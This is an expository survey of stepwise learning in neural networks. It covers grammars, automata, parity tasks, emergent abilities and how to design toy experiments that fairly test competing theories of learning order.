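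A key and a query can't be the first pair to grow, because changing where a head attends has almost no effect while its value and output weights are near zero. Attention came late in the trigger experiment for the same reason. The value and output weights do have a gradient from the beginning, because a softmax head with zero scores still averages over the context.

The theorem also needs assumptions about the path of training, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked in experiments. They then trained ordinary vision and language transformers, without diagonal matrices or especially small weights. The change in the weights since the start of training had low rank, and its rank grew gradually. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. The change starts at zero whatever the mechanism, so its rank has to grow from zero, and a gradual increase doesn't show that the network learned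 in separate steps.

Removing the softmax allows a more exact analysis. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies in-context linear regression with two forms of linear attention, one in which a single matrix replaces each head's key and query weights, and one that keeps them separate, as real transformers do. With enough heads, both forms can compute the same functions, and training leads both to the same solution.

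The merged form learned everything in one abrupt drop. It is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with a single output, which has only one component to learn. In the separate form, each head multiplies three small quantities: a value weight $v$, a key vector and a query vector. While they are small,

$$\frac{dv}{dt}\propto\lambda^2v^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is now the variance of the inputs along one of their principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for most, second most and so on of their variation. The waiting time is therefore proportional to $1/\lambda^2$. For four components whose variances add up to 1, and long sequences, the theory gives:

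| Variance of the component | Loss after learning it | Waiting time, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 16 |

Simulated networks learned the components in this order, and their losses plateaued close to the values predicted after correcting for sequence length. Each of the 16 possible subsets of four components gives a point where the gradient is zero, but training from small weights visited only five of these points. If training stops on a plateau, the network performs regression on the strongest components and ignores the rest.

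But a step doesn't always add a single component. Real heads have several key and query pairs that share the same value weights, and once those value weights have grown, the other pairs in the head grow quickly. With eight components, Zhang, Singh and colleagues saw eight clear plateaus when each head had one pair, four when it had two and two when it had four. The number of drops in the loss therefore gives the number of heads, not components. When they put the softmax back, the basic contrast remained between one drop for merged weights and several for separate ones.

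Whether the heads learn in sequence also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses the same kind of linear attention under an idealized version of Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of a matrix's update across directions. In this analysis, all the heads learn at the same time.

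## Rules, grammars and automata learned level by level

In the attention experiments, a network could learn to use a long context without first learning to use a short one. In other tasks, the later steps depend more on the earlier ones. In language, for example, words combine into phrases and phrases into clauses, so a network that can't group words has little to build clauses from. Depth matters in such tasks because each layer can work on the results of the one before. Researchers have studied these tasks using artificial grammars, Boolean functions, puzzles and simple automata. Some networks learned the levels in order, while others reached the right answers another way.

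### Finding hidden symbols by their correlations

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model. In this artificial grammar, a label expands into a short row of symbols, each of those expands into a row of lower-level symbols, and so on. The network sees only the bottom row and has to work out the label. Five numbers describe the grammar:

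- $n_c$ is the number of labels.
- $v$ is the number of different symbols at each level.
- $m$ is the number of rules per symbol, so each symbol can turn into any of $m$ different rows.
- $s$ is the number of symbols in each of those rows.
- $L$ is the number of levels, so an input has $s^L$ symbols.

The researchers draw the rules at random once for each grammar, and no two symbols can produce the same row.

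Suppose $s=2$ and a hidden symbol A can turn into either "fg" or "hf". Cagnetta and colleagues call such pairs synonyms, because swapping one for the other never changes the label. The label affects the pair only through A. If 20% of the inputs with A in the first position have label 1, then so do 20% of the inputs that start with "fg" and 20% of those that start with "hf". Pairs from a different hidden symbol will usually have a different percentage, because the rules are random. A learner can therefore sort the pairs into groups by how they correlate with the labels, without seeing the hidden symbols. It can then replace each pair with its group and do the same at the next level, where the input is half as long.

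The number of examples this takes depends on how much the percentages differ. From a given label, $m^L$ sequences of rule choices lead to a pair in a given position, and they are spread over $mv$ possible pairs. Each pair therefore comes up in about $m^L/(mv)$ ways, give or take the square root of that number, which makes the relative difference between pairs about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$. In a training set of $P$ examples, each combination of a pair and a label occurs about $P/(n_cmv)$ times, so the relative sampling error is about $\sqrt{n_cmv/P}$. The error shrinks to the size of the difference when

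$$P\approx n_c\,m^L.$$

For a grammar with eight labels, three levels, eight symbols per level, and eight rules per symbol that each produce a row of two symbols, the formula gives 4,096 examples. The grammar can generate about 16.8 million inputs. In experiments, the number of examples needed by convolutional networks with one more layer than the grammar had levels closely matched the formula. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a large fraction of all possible inputs, even for a grammar with two levels. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed far more data.

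Cagnetta and colleagues then removed the correlations by choosing rules that made every pair equally common under every label. Deep networks did little better than guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Parity is the simplest grammar of this kind. So depth helps only if partial progress also lowers the error, as it does with a staircase function.

In this version of the task, the network began to treat synonyms as interchangeable at about the same training set size for every level, rather than one level at a time. This is probably because the lowest level is the hardest to learn. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) also identifies it as the step that requires $m^L$ examples, up to constants. If the network could see the symbols one level up, the task would be a grammar with two levels, for which the formula gives only 512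 examples. A training set large enough for the lowest level is therefore more than large enough for the others.

### More data reveals higher levels

The order becomes visible when the network has to predict the last symbol of the row instead of the label. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, worked out how strongly the last symbol correlates with earlier ones. Its closest neighbours share its parent, those further away share only a grandparent, and so on, and the correlation weakens with each generation. A small training set reveals only the correlations between close relatives. To detect those that pass through a common ancestor $\ell$ levels up, a learner needs about

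$$P_\ell\approx\frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-m/v^{s-1}}$$

examples. The numerator counts the choices that determine two such symbols: $v$ for the ancestor, $m$ for its rule, and $m^2$ for each generation below, because the two branches develop separately.

For a grammar with 32 symbols, eight rules per symbol, rows of two and three levels, the theory gives:

| Levels learned | Examples needed | Average number of candidates left for the last symbol |
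|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 340 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

The test losses of transformers trained on this grammar fell in steps at roughly these training set sizes. When Cagnetta and Wyart limited a transformer's context window, its loss stopped falling after the corresponding step, so the improvements came from using more of the context. They also measured how the internal activity of convolutional networks responded to changing either a hidden symbol or only the rule that expanded it. At about the predicted training set sizes, the activity stopped responding to the choice of rule but still responded to the symbol. This is good evidence that the networks represented the hidden symbols and hadn't just memorized longer strings.

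These are steps in the amount of data, and each point on the curve is a separately trained network. Stepwise learning within one training run is a separate claim, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports it for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. On the random hierarchy model, the number of training steps they needed to learn the rules up to level $\ell$ grew in proportion to $vm^{\ell+1}$, provided there were enough examples. With eight rules per symbol, each further level should take eight times as long as the last.

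Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the sharp steps to simplifications, such as a fixed tree and equally likely rules, that make the toy data more regular than real text. In Shakespeare's plays, the correlation between two characters falls smoothly with their distance $t$, roughly as $t^{-1.4}$. They therefore predicted that the data needed to use a context of $t$ characters would grow as $t^{2.8}$, so doubling the context would take about seven times as much data. The losses of small transformers levelled off as predicted.

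In real languages, a reader also has to work out where each phrase begins and ends. In "the complex houses students", for example, "houses" is a verb, but "the complex houses" could be a phrase by itself. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, added this difficulty by letting each symbol expand into either two or three others. They designed an algorithm that infers the rules from correlations between the label and neighbouring symbols, one level at a time, and predicted that networks would need about as many examples as the algorithm:

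$$P\approx\left(\frac{2}{p_2^2}\right)^{L-1}v\,m_3\,m_2^{L-1}.$$

Here $p_2$ is the probability that a symbol expands into two, and $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol rules. For three levels and a fixed, fairly high level of ambiguity, this grows as the fifth power of the vocabulary size, which convolutional networks matched. At low ambiguity, it grows only as the square, which transformers matched. A network with the possible branch lengths built in needed far fewer examples than a transformer, but that number grew at the same rate.

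Parley and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes an algorithm rather than gradient descent. In the fixed-tree model, one gradient step is provably enough for a simplified network to group the lowest-level synonyms, but it isn't clear how training carries out the later stages. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) points out that the problem would be easy if the learner could see the hidden symbols, because it could then read off the rules.

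Other grammar experiments suggest that models start learning higher levels before they finish learning lower ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) found that transformers learned the lowest levels fastest, but kept getting better at them while learning higher ones. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) found that small transformers learned all the subgrammars of a grammar in parallel. These results may be compatible, because a subgrammar can contain several levels, and parts that all improve from the start can still finish at different times. *Unraveling Syntax* also found that small models could do better if they trained on a subgrammar first.

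### Products built from other products

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, published in July, proved that some functions with many levels require a network whose depth grows with the input. In a hierarchical staircase function, each product of bits in the target is a product of a few single bits or of a few shorter products that also appear in the target. Their main example for eight bits is proportional to

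$$\tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8)+\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8)+x_1x_2\cdots x_8.$$

The pairs, the products of four and the product of eight contribute equally to the function's average square. The function's leap is only 2, since the pairs contain every variable, but the leap is a less reliable guide here because every bit matters.

The proof of learnability uses a network with one more layer than the number of levels, so 1,024 bits require 11 layers. The first layer tests all 523,776 pairs of bits, keeps the 512 that help to predict the target, and passes them on. The next layer tests products of two items from a list of the original bits and the surviving pairs, and so on. The learner never checks all $2^{1024}$ possible products, and it never receives labels for the intermediate ones. If two combinations give the same product, the first one the learner reaches accounts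 for all of that product's contribution to the target, so the second gets a weight of zero. The time and data required grow only polynomially with the number of bits.

A constant-depth network can't even represent such a function accurately, however long it trains. Ren and colleagues show that the network's output is close to a polynomial whose terms each multiply far fewer than $\sqrt d$ of the $d$ input bits. At least a third of the function's average square comes from products of more bits, so the network must miss a substantial part of the function.

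This lower bound assumes smooth activation functions such as tanh, which excludes ReLU, and a number of neurons that grows polynomially. It also assumes a tight limit on the size of each layer's weight matrix, and would fail without that limit. One sine-wave neuron can compute any parity, so a single hidden layer with fewer than $d$ of them could represent the whole target. But the neuron for the longest product would need a weight of $\pi/2$ on every bit, giving its weight vector a length of about $1.6\sqrt d$, which is more than the theorem allows.

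The training procedure is also unusual. It adjusts one weight at a time, finishes each layer before starting the next, uses fresh data for each layer and sets small weights to zero. The network learns the levels in order because the procedure imposes that order. Ren and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training of all the layers together would also find the levels.

### Potions that transform stones

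A transformer trained in the ordinary way doesn't have to assign one layer to each level. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a four-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters on a puzzle about magic potions. Each cube in the puzzle has eight of 108 possible stones at its corners, and applying a potion turns one stone into a neighbouring one. The potions come in three opposite pairs, one for each axis of the cube. The potions' effects differ between cubes, so the model must infer them from examples in its input.

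In the first task, the examples left out one pair of potions, and the model had to predict the effect of a potion from that pair. Without those potions, the cube splits into two unconnected halves of four stones each, and the answer is always in the half that doesn't contain the starting stone. Saha and colleagues broke the model's accuracy down into three factors: choosing one of the eight stones in the cube, choosing the correct half, and choosing the correct stone within that half. The model learned the first by about epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the third by about epoch 240, and the second by about epoch 320.

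This order is possible because the stones also carry a reward value that follows a fixed pattern around every cube. The model could use that pattern to recognize the neighbours of the starting stone without knowing how the halves fit together. Only one of the three neighbours is in the correct half, so the model could pick it out once it knew the half. The other two are in the wrong half, so the model's accuracy at choosing the half temporarily fell below chance while it was learning to favour neighbours. This partial solution lowered performance on one component while improving overall accuracy, as happened with the flying salmon in the linear network.

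The researchers repeated the training, freezing one layer at a time at different epochs, to find out which layers had to keep changing. Freezing any of the transformer layers soon after the first stage substantially delayed the later stages. It sometimes prevented the model from learning to choose the correct half within 1,000 epochs. Freezing the same layer later had less effect, and eventually none. Saha and colleagues call the period in which a layer must remain trainable its plasticity window. The token embeddings, which convert each token to a vector before the first layer, had a much shorter window than the transformer layers.

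These interventions are stronger evidence than watching the weights change, and they suggest that the later stages depend on changes in several layers at once. But they don't show that a skill is located in a particular layer, because freezing one layer also forces the others to adapt to it.

The other two tasks were the reverse of each other. For composition, the model received the effect of each individual potion and had to predict the result of applying two to five in a row. For decomposition, it received only the results of longer sequences, all of the same length, and had to predict the effect of one potion.

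The model learned composition in about the same time whatever the length of the sequence. It first narrowed its guesses to the eight stones, then to those reachable in the given number of steps, and finally to the right one. In decomposition, it also narrowed its guesses to the eight stones quickly, but its accuracy then stayed at 12.5%, or one in eight, for a period that grew with the length of the sequences. Once it had learned which four stones a potion could produce, it soon learned to choose the right one. The researchers looked for an intermediate stage during the long plateau and found none.

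The comparison is limited because Saha and colleagues used three random starts and analysed only runs that reached near-perfect accuracy, and because decomposition was very sensitive to the training settings. The composition result also doesn't show that the model applied the potions one by one. On a cube, the final stone depends only on the last potion used from each of the three pairs. The model could therefore answer a five-step question by finding at most three potions and ignoring the rest, which would explain why longer sequences weren't harder to learn.

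### Shortcuts through an automaton

The potion puzzle is a small automaton, with the stones as its states and the potions as the symbols it reads. Its state changes by a fixed rule,

$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the state after symbol $\sigma_t$. For running parity, the state is a single bit that flips at every 1. The obvious method takes one step per symbol, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of symbols it reads.

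Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed how a transformer can simulate an automaton with fewer layers than the sequence has symbols. Each symbol defines a function from old states to new ones, and two functions in a row can be combined into one. A network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols, because they can combine up to $2^7=128$ functions. Liu and colleagues call any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence a shortcut, and proved that every automaton has a shortcut of this pairwise kind with a manageable number of neurons.

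Marchetti and colleagues found the same advantage for combining $k$ operations such as rotations. Their two-layer networks needed on the order of $2^k$ neurons, but the researchers could construct a recurrent network that took $k$ steps and a deep one that took about $\log k$ layers. They didn't show that training would produce either of these.

Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. For parity, one attention head can count the ones by averaging over all the symbols, and the layer's neurons can then look up whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed depth is enough for every automaton that can be built from counters and simple memory units. Tracking the order of five objects as they swap places can't be broken down in this way, and the depth has to grow with the length of the input unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

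They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs at a suitable depth predicted the states with over 99% accuracy, though more complex automata required more layers. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell after rising. So training can find shortcuts, but these experiments provide little evidence for any particular order of learning.

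The shortcuts failed outside the training data. Nearly all random sequences of 100 bits contain between 35 and 65 ones. A count of 80 hardly ever occurs in training, so training does not push a network that counts the ones and looks up the answer to store the right answer for that count. The shortcut networks' accuracy on parity fell when the researchers changed the proportion of ones or used longer sequences, while a recurrent network, which updates an internal state after each symbol, stayed at 100%. A test on the training distribution could hardly have distinguished the two kinds of network.

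Later work supports this picture but doesn't settle which shortcuts networks use. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models to track permutations. Some models showed signs of an algorithm that combines neighbouring steps, and others showed signs of a variant that also uses parity. These signs are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that a transformer's depth fundamentally limits how well it can track a state when each update depends on the last, and that trained models often rely on solutions that work only up to a certain length.

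A transformer can avoid the limit by writing out each state before computing the next, as in the chain-of-thought approach to parity. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this and biased their attention towards recent symbols, accuracy on parity stayed perfect for longer sequences. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports the same ability for several harder automata, including one with 60 states from the class with no known fixed-depth shortcut.

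### From a tree of memories to an exact algorithm

A recurrent network can represent the step-by-step method directly, but fitting its training data doesn't require it to work on longer sequences. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) investigates why it sometimes does. In the paper, a recurrent network of 100 neurons trained on the running parity of every bit sequence up to length 10 gave correct answers for sequences of up to 10,000 bits.

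To see how this happened, they extracted an automaton from the network after each epoch. They treated the network's internal activity after each sequence as a state, so sequences that produced the same activity shared a state. At first there were only a few states, with random outputs. As the network fitted the training data, these grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each sequence. Then, as the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged that every transition led to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the error dropped for all sequence lengths at once.

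States can merge because the network's output changes smoothly with its internal activity. Suppose that two sequences should have the same answer and the network gets only one of them right. Moving the second sequence's activity towards the first's then also moves its output towards the right answer, so gradient descent can pull the two together. A simplified model of this attraction predicts that two states merge only if they require the same output after every possible continuation, and if

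$$C<N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. $C$ is an unknown constant, and $G$ is the average factor by which the untrained network multiplies the distance between two states at each step. With small starting weights, $G$ is below 1. If $G$ is 0.5, increasing $m$ from 3 to 8 makes the right-hand side 32 times larger, so longer sequences should merge more easily.

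The experiments agreed with several parts of this prediction. All 103,460 pairs that merged required the same outputs after every continuation, and mergers appeared only above a certain sequence length. With too little data or starting weights that were too large, the network still fitted the training set but did no better than chance on sequences of 100 bits. Accuracy jumped from 50% to 100% at the boundary between this regime and the one where the network generalized. The final automaton had many more than the two states that parity requires, but a standard procedure for removing redundant states reduced it to those two. Networks trained on randomly generated automata behaved similarly.

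This differs from learning a grammar level by level. The network first stores the sequences separately and only later learns the compact rule, so the number of states rises and then falls, like the learning coefficient during grokking. The mergers also reduce the training loss little further, so they don't fit the definition of stepwise learning very well, even though they determine whether the network generalizes. However, van Rossem and Saxe's model explains the mergers without weight decay.

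Their model describes only pairs of nearby states, and it doesn't fully apply to transformers. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, the researchers found no clear merging in the hidden layer. The attention patterns did grow in number and then merge, but it isn't yet known how such mergers could produce an algorithm in a transformer.

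## How to make a toy model a fair test of a theory

Every theory of stepwise learning predicts a staircase-shaped loss curve, so observing one doesn't favor any particular theory. A smooth curve doesn't rule any of them out either.

A fair test needs theories that predict different results, and it helps to write the predictions down before running the test. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely state beforehand what they expect a model to do.

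### What would separate the accounts

| Account | What determines the order | What determines the waiting time | A change that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | How many new variables a term adds to those the network has found | About $d^{\max(k-1,1)}$ updates for a leap of $k$ among $d$ inputs | Add or remove an intermediate term |
| Singular values | How strongly an input pattern correlates with its output pattern | $1/s$ for strength $s$, times a logarithm that depends on the starting weights | Change a component's strength but not its frequency |
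| Frequency | The share $p$ of examples that need the skill | $1/p$ under plain gradient descent | Change a skill's frequency but not its strength |
| Fit against complexity | How far a solution lowers the loss, relative to the rise in its learning coefficient | The number of examples $n$ at which $n/\log n=\Delta\lambda/\Delta L$ | Change the number of different examples but not the number of updates |

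Halving a skill's frequency while doubling the size of its correct outputs distinguishes three of these accounts. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, where each skill behaves like one component of a linear network, a skill grows at a rate proportional to its frequency times the size of its output. The change leaves that product the same, so the singular-value account predicts almost the same waiting time. The frequency account, taken literally, predicts a longer one. The account based on a trade-off between fit and complexity predicts an earlier switch, because the loss that the skill removes is proportional to its frequency times the square of its output, and therefore doubles.

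The same paper also shows a stricter way to test a theory than looking at a curve. Its model starts with the skills built in, whereas a real network has to discover them. To account for this difference, the researchers compared the model with a network trained on only one parity task, and found that they had to slow the model down by a factor of 22. With no further fitting, the model then predicted when a network would learn each of five parity tasks of different frequencies. The prediction could easily have been wrong. But all five tasks were parities of three bits, and the model's formula is the linear network's S-shaped curve with frequency in place of strength, so the success supports both accounts equally.

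### An illustration: a common hard skill and a rare easy one

The following design is only an illustration, and its numbers are predictions, not results. A network receives $d$ random bits and a switch. When the switch is on, the label is the parity of three secret bits, which has a leap of 3. When it is off, the label is the majority vote of three other secret bits. As a sum of products, the majority is

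$$\tfrac12\,(z_4+z_5+z_6-z_4z_5z_6),$$

which has a leap of 1, since each bit also appears alone. Both skills use three bits and give labels of $+1$ or $-1$, so they differ mainly in leap and in frequency. The experimenter makes the parity common and the majority rare.

The leap conjecture has no term for frequency. The simplest way to add one is to assume that a skill improves only on its own examples, which means dividing the predicted number of updates by $p$:

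| Input bits | Parity / majority examples | Updates for parity | Updates for majority | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% / 20% | 12,500 | 500 | Majority |
| 400 | 80% / 20% | 200,000 | 2,000 | Majority |
| 100 | 99.9% / 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | Parity |
| 400 | 99.9% / 0.1% | 160,000 | 400,000 | Parity |

On this reckoning, the network learns the parity first only if it is more than $d$ times as common as the majority.

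That calculation gives each skill its own best step size, but in a single run all the skills share one. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) analyzed a shared step size for a target that is a sum of components on $d$-dimensional Gaussian inputs, all with the same even leap $k > 2$. They proved that the waiting time, counted as updates multiplied by step size, is about $d^{k/2-1}/a$ for a component of strength $a$. Extending the rule to a leap of 3 gives $\sqrt d/a$, while a leap of 1 should take about $1/a$ whatever the dimension. The learning order would then reverse when the parity is about $\sqrt d$ times as common as the leap-1 skill, which is 10 times for 100 bits and 20 times for 400. The illustration uses frequency ratios as far apart as 4 and 999 so that all four rows of the table keep their predicted order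 under either rule.

The other accounts disagree with some or all of these rows:

- By frequency alone, the network learns the parity first in every row, and the number of input bits makes no difference.
- The singular-value account depends on what counts as a component. None of the parity's bits correlates with the label, so a linear network would learn part of the majority and never learn the parity. If each skill is a ready-made component, strength equals frequency, and the parity comes first in every row.
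- In the trade between fit and complexity, the order depends on each skill's learning coefficient divided by its frequency. With shares of 80% and 20%, the majority comes first only if the parity's coefficient is more than four times as large. An experimenter could check this beforehand by estimating the coefficients of networks that know only one skill.

A reversal between the first and third rows would therefore count against frequency alone and against both versions of the singular-value account. But the trade between fit and complexity can also produce a reversal. To distinguish it from the leap account, the experimenter can find the frequency ratio at which the order flips, then add irrelevant input bits and find the ratio again. The leap account predicts that the ratio grows like $d$ or $\sqrt d$. The free-energy formula predicts that it stays roughly the same, because the extra bits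 should raise both learning coefficients by similar factors.

In the closest published experiment, Minniti and colleagues reversed the order of a parent task and its child by making the child more common, but they didn't vary the number of input bits.

### Scores that create steps

Suppose the experimenter runs this design and counts a skill as learned when accuracy passes 90%. The linear part of the majority, $\tfrac12(z_4+z_5+z_6)$, always has the right sign, so a network that has learned only this part scores 100%, even though a quarter of the original squared error remains. The parity has no simpler part that raises accuracy in this way, so a threshold on accuracy favours the majority before training starts.

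Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the general case in 2023. They were discussing abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger, but the arithmetic applies equally to training time. If a model gets each token right with probability $q$, and an answer counts only when all $L$ tokens are right, then

$$\text{accuracy}\approx q^{L}.$$

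As per-token accuracy $q$ rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on five-token answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model that is right once in 200 attempts will score zero on about 60% of 100-question tests.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large benchmark collection, appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks just by choosing a harsher scoring method.

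This explains many jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked multiple-choice tests during training with three scores, two of them continuous, and reported that all three began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps and leave others. In a toy model, researchers can easily address this by plotting the loss on each skill and checking whether the skills are still learned in the same order when the threshold changes.

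### Averages over random seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a different source of jumps. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. The two groups remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

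A single seed can show a jump where the average over seeds shows a gentle slope, and both curves are accurate. Averages can also hide the order of learning. If the network learns the parity long before the majority in half the runs and long after it in the other half, the average times will be about equal, and the network will appear to learn both together. The experimenter should therefore record the order within each run.

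Random seeds can also change the order in which components are learned for reasons that a theory already covers. In Ren and colleagues' network, the wait before the network learns a component depends on how closely some neuron points towards it at the start. For $k=4$, a starting overlap 1.5 times as large cuts the wait by a factor of 2.25, which is enough for the network to learn a weaker component before a stronger one.

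### Settings chosen to suit the theory

Theorists often prove their results under conditions that people avoid in practice. Ren and colleagues, for instance, start from weights smaller than a high power of $1/d$. Results with such tiny weights can show that a mechanism exists, but they give little evidence about whether it matters at ordinary scales. The steps may blur at those scales, so the order of learning is a better thing to check than the shape of the curve.

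Another such condition is fresh data for every update, which the leap conjecture assumes. When a network reuses examples, Abbe and colleagues expect a different rule, under which about $d^{\max(k/2,1)}$ distinct examples are enough. For the parity in the illustration, with 100 input bits, that is 1,000 examples instead of 10,000.

Repeating training examples can also change how fast a network learns. In *Sometimes less is more*, from October 2026, a transformer had to find the parity of 9 secret bits out of 18 within 10,000 updates. With 8,000 training examples, it reached 76% accuracy on new inputs. With 80,000 examples, it did no better than guessing, even on its training data, and fresh examples at every update gave the same result. When allowed to train ten times longer on the 80,000 examples, it reached 100%, so the more varied data had slowed training without making the task impossible.

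This is a problem for using the free-energy formula to predict training. If $n$ is the number of different examples, a larger $n$ should favour the parity, because the parity fits the data better than guessing does. But the opposite happened when the number of updates was fixed.

The choice of optimizer also matters, because most of the theory describes plain gradient descent, while most people train with Adam. *Physics of Skill Learning* found that rarity delays a skill much less under Adam. The predicted wait of 100,000 updates for the rarest majority in the illustration comes from its rarity, so Adam could shorten it a lot and perhaps reverse the order of learning. But plain gradient descent is sensitive to the learning rate and does badly on parities. *Sometimes less is more* avoided it for these reasons, since a failure would have been hard to interpret. The obvious solution is to run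 both optimizers and state the frequency prediction separately for each.

### Whether simple patterns are merely common

Networks trained on natural data tend to learn simple statistics first. Image classifiers learn differences between the averages of the classes, then correlations between pairs of pixels, then more complicated relations. Language models match the frequencies of single words before those of pairs and triples. Researchers usually call this a simplicity bias. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may instead be biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that the common patterns happen to be simple because of nature or the way people collect data.

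Complex patterns tend to be rarer than simple ones, partly because adding a condition to a pattern can never make it more common. A pattern that requires two particular bits to be on occurs in a quarter of random inputs, and one that requires a third bit as well occurs in an eighth. Complex patterns that are as common as simple ones are therefore hard to find in ordinary text, so the order in which a network learns patterns from it doesn't show whether it learns some later because they are complex or because they are rare.

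Toy models can separate the effect of a pattern's frequency on learning order from the effect of its simplicity. On uniformly random $\pm 1$ bits, every product of bits equals $+1$ exactly half the time, however many factors it has, and every training example carries information about all the products. Frequency therefore can't fully account for learning order, since it can't explain why a network finds $z_1$ in a hundred steps and a product with four new variables in a million. But frequency does matter in the multitask parity experiments, where difficulty is constant. This is a serious problem for studies of natural data, because whenever frequency and difficulty vary together, some of the apparent preference for simple patterns could be a preference for common ones.

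### Changing one thing and training again

A theory in which one piece of structure helps another form also predicts what happens when the first piece is missing. In the illustration, the experimenter could add a third skill whose label is $z_1z_2$, the product of two of the parity's three secret bits. The parity's remaining leap would then be 1, and its predicted wait would fall from the order of $d^2$ to the order of $d$. If frequency alone determined the wait, the extra skill should slow the learning of the parity slightly, because it uses up some of the examples.

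Testing whether the product of two relevant bits helps a network learn the parity requires a control, because adding any third skill changes the mix of data and might help the network in some general way. A comparison group should get the product of two irrelevant bits instead, equally often. If only the product of relevant bits speeds up learning of the parity, it is a stepping stone. Michaud and colleagues ran a test of this kind by removing the basic parity tasks instead of adding one.

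Researchers can test the weights in a similar way by freezing or fixing part of a network, as in the experiments on induction heads and on potions. Biderman and colleagues also recommend shifting when a structure forms, to see whether the ability that supposedly depends on it shifts too.

The choice of training data can even determine which finished solution a network learns. *Patterning*, published in January 2026, uses the free-energy preference for less complex solutions to do this. It estimates how giving more weight to a training example would change each solution's learning coefficient, then adds examples that make the unwanted solution more complex.

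The paper's main test trained transformers to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a network could get a perfect training score either by checking the nesting or by only counting brackets. The omitted strings show which rule a network learned, because only a network that checks nesting rejects them. Average accuracy on these strings was 31% across 100 networks trained on the original data.

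The researchers first added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. As intended, the measured coefficient rose for networks that checked nesting and hardly changed for those that counted. But all 100 new networks learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.4%. The researchers then added strings with nearly equal counts whose closing brackets often ran ahead of the opening ones. They intended this to make counting more complex, but the coefficients fell for both kinds of network, and more for those that checked nesting. Accuracy still rose to 50%, so the intervention worked, but not for the reason they had chosen it.

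The first result shows impressive control, but it is less impressive as evidence for the free-energy theory because a simpler explanation fits both results. Strings that go wrong only at the end give the model good practice at comparing totals, and strings in which closing brackets run ahead early give it good practice at checking the order. Each set would strengthen the gradient towards the rule it exercises, which is enough for a greedy account to explain both results. Separating the explanations would require examples that raise a rule's learning coefficient and also exercise that rule.

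The paper also weighted the training data of a small language model according to how strongly each token involved repeated text. Ignoring the most relevant tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Counting them two or four times made the heads form earlier, and counting them four times often produced three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

### Seven theories of transformers against trained ones

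Two studies from October 2026 tested existing theories on a larger scale. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) worked out whether each of seven theories of what transformers can do predicts that each of 19 tasks is easy or hard, then trained small transformers on all 19 tasks. Most of these theories concern what a transformer can represent, not the order in which it learns, but the same method would also suit theories of learning order.

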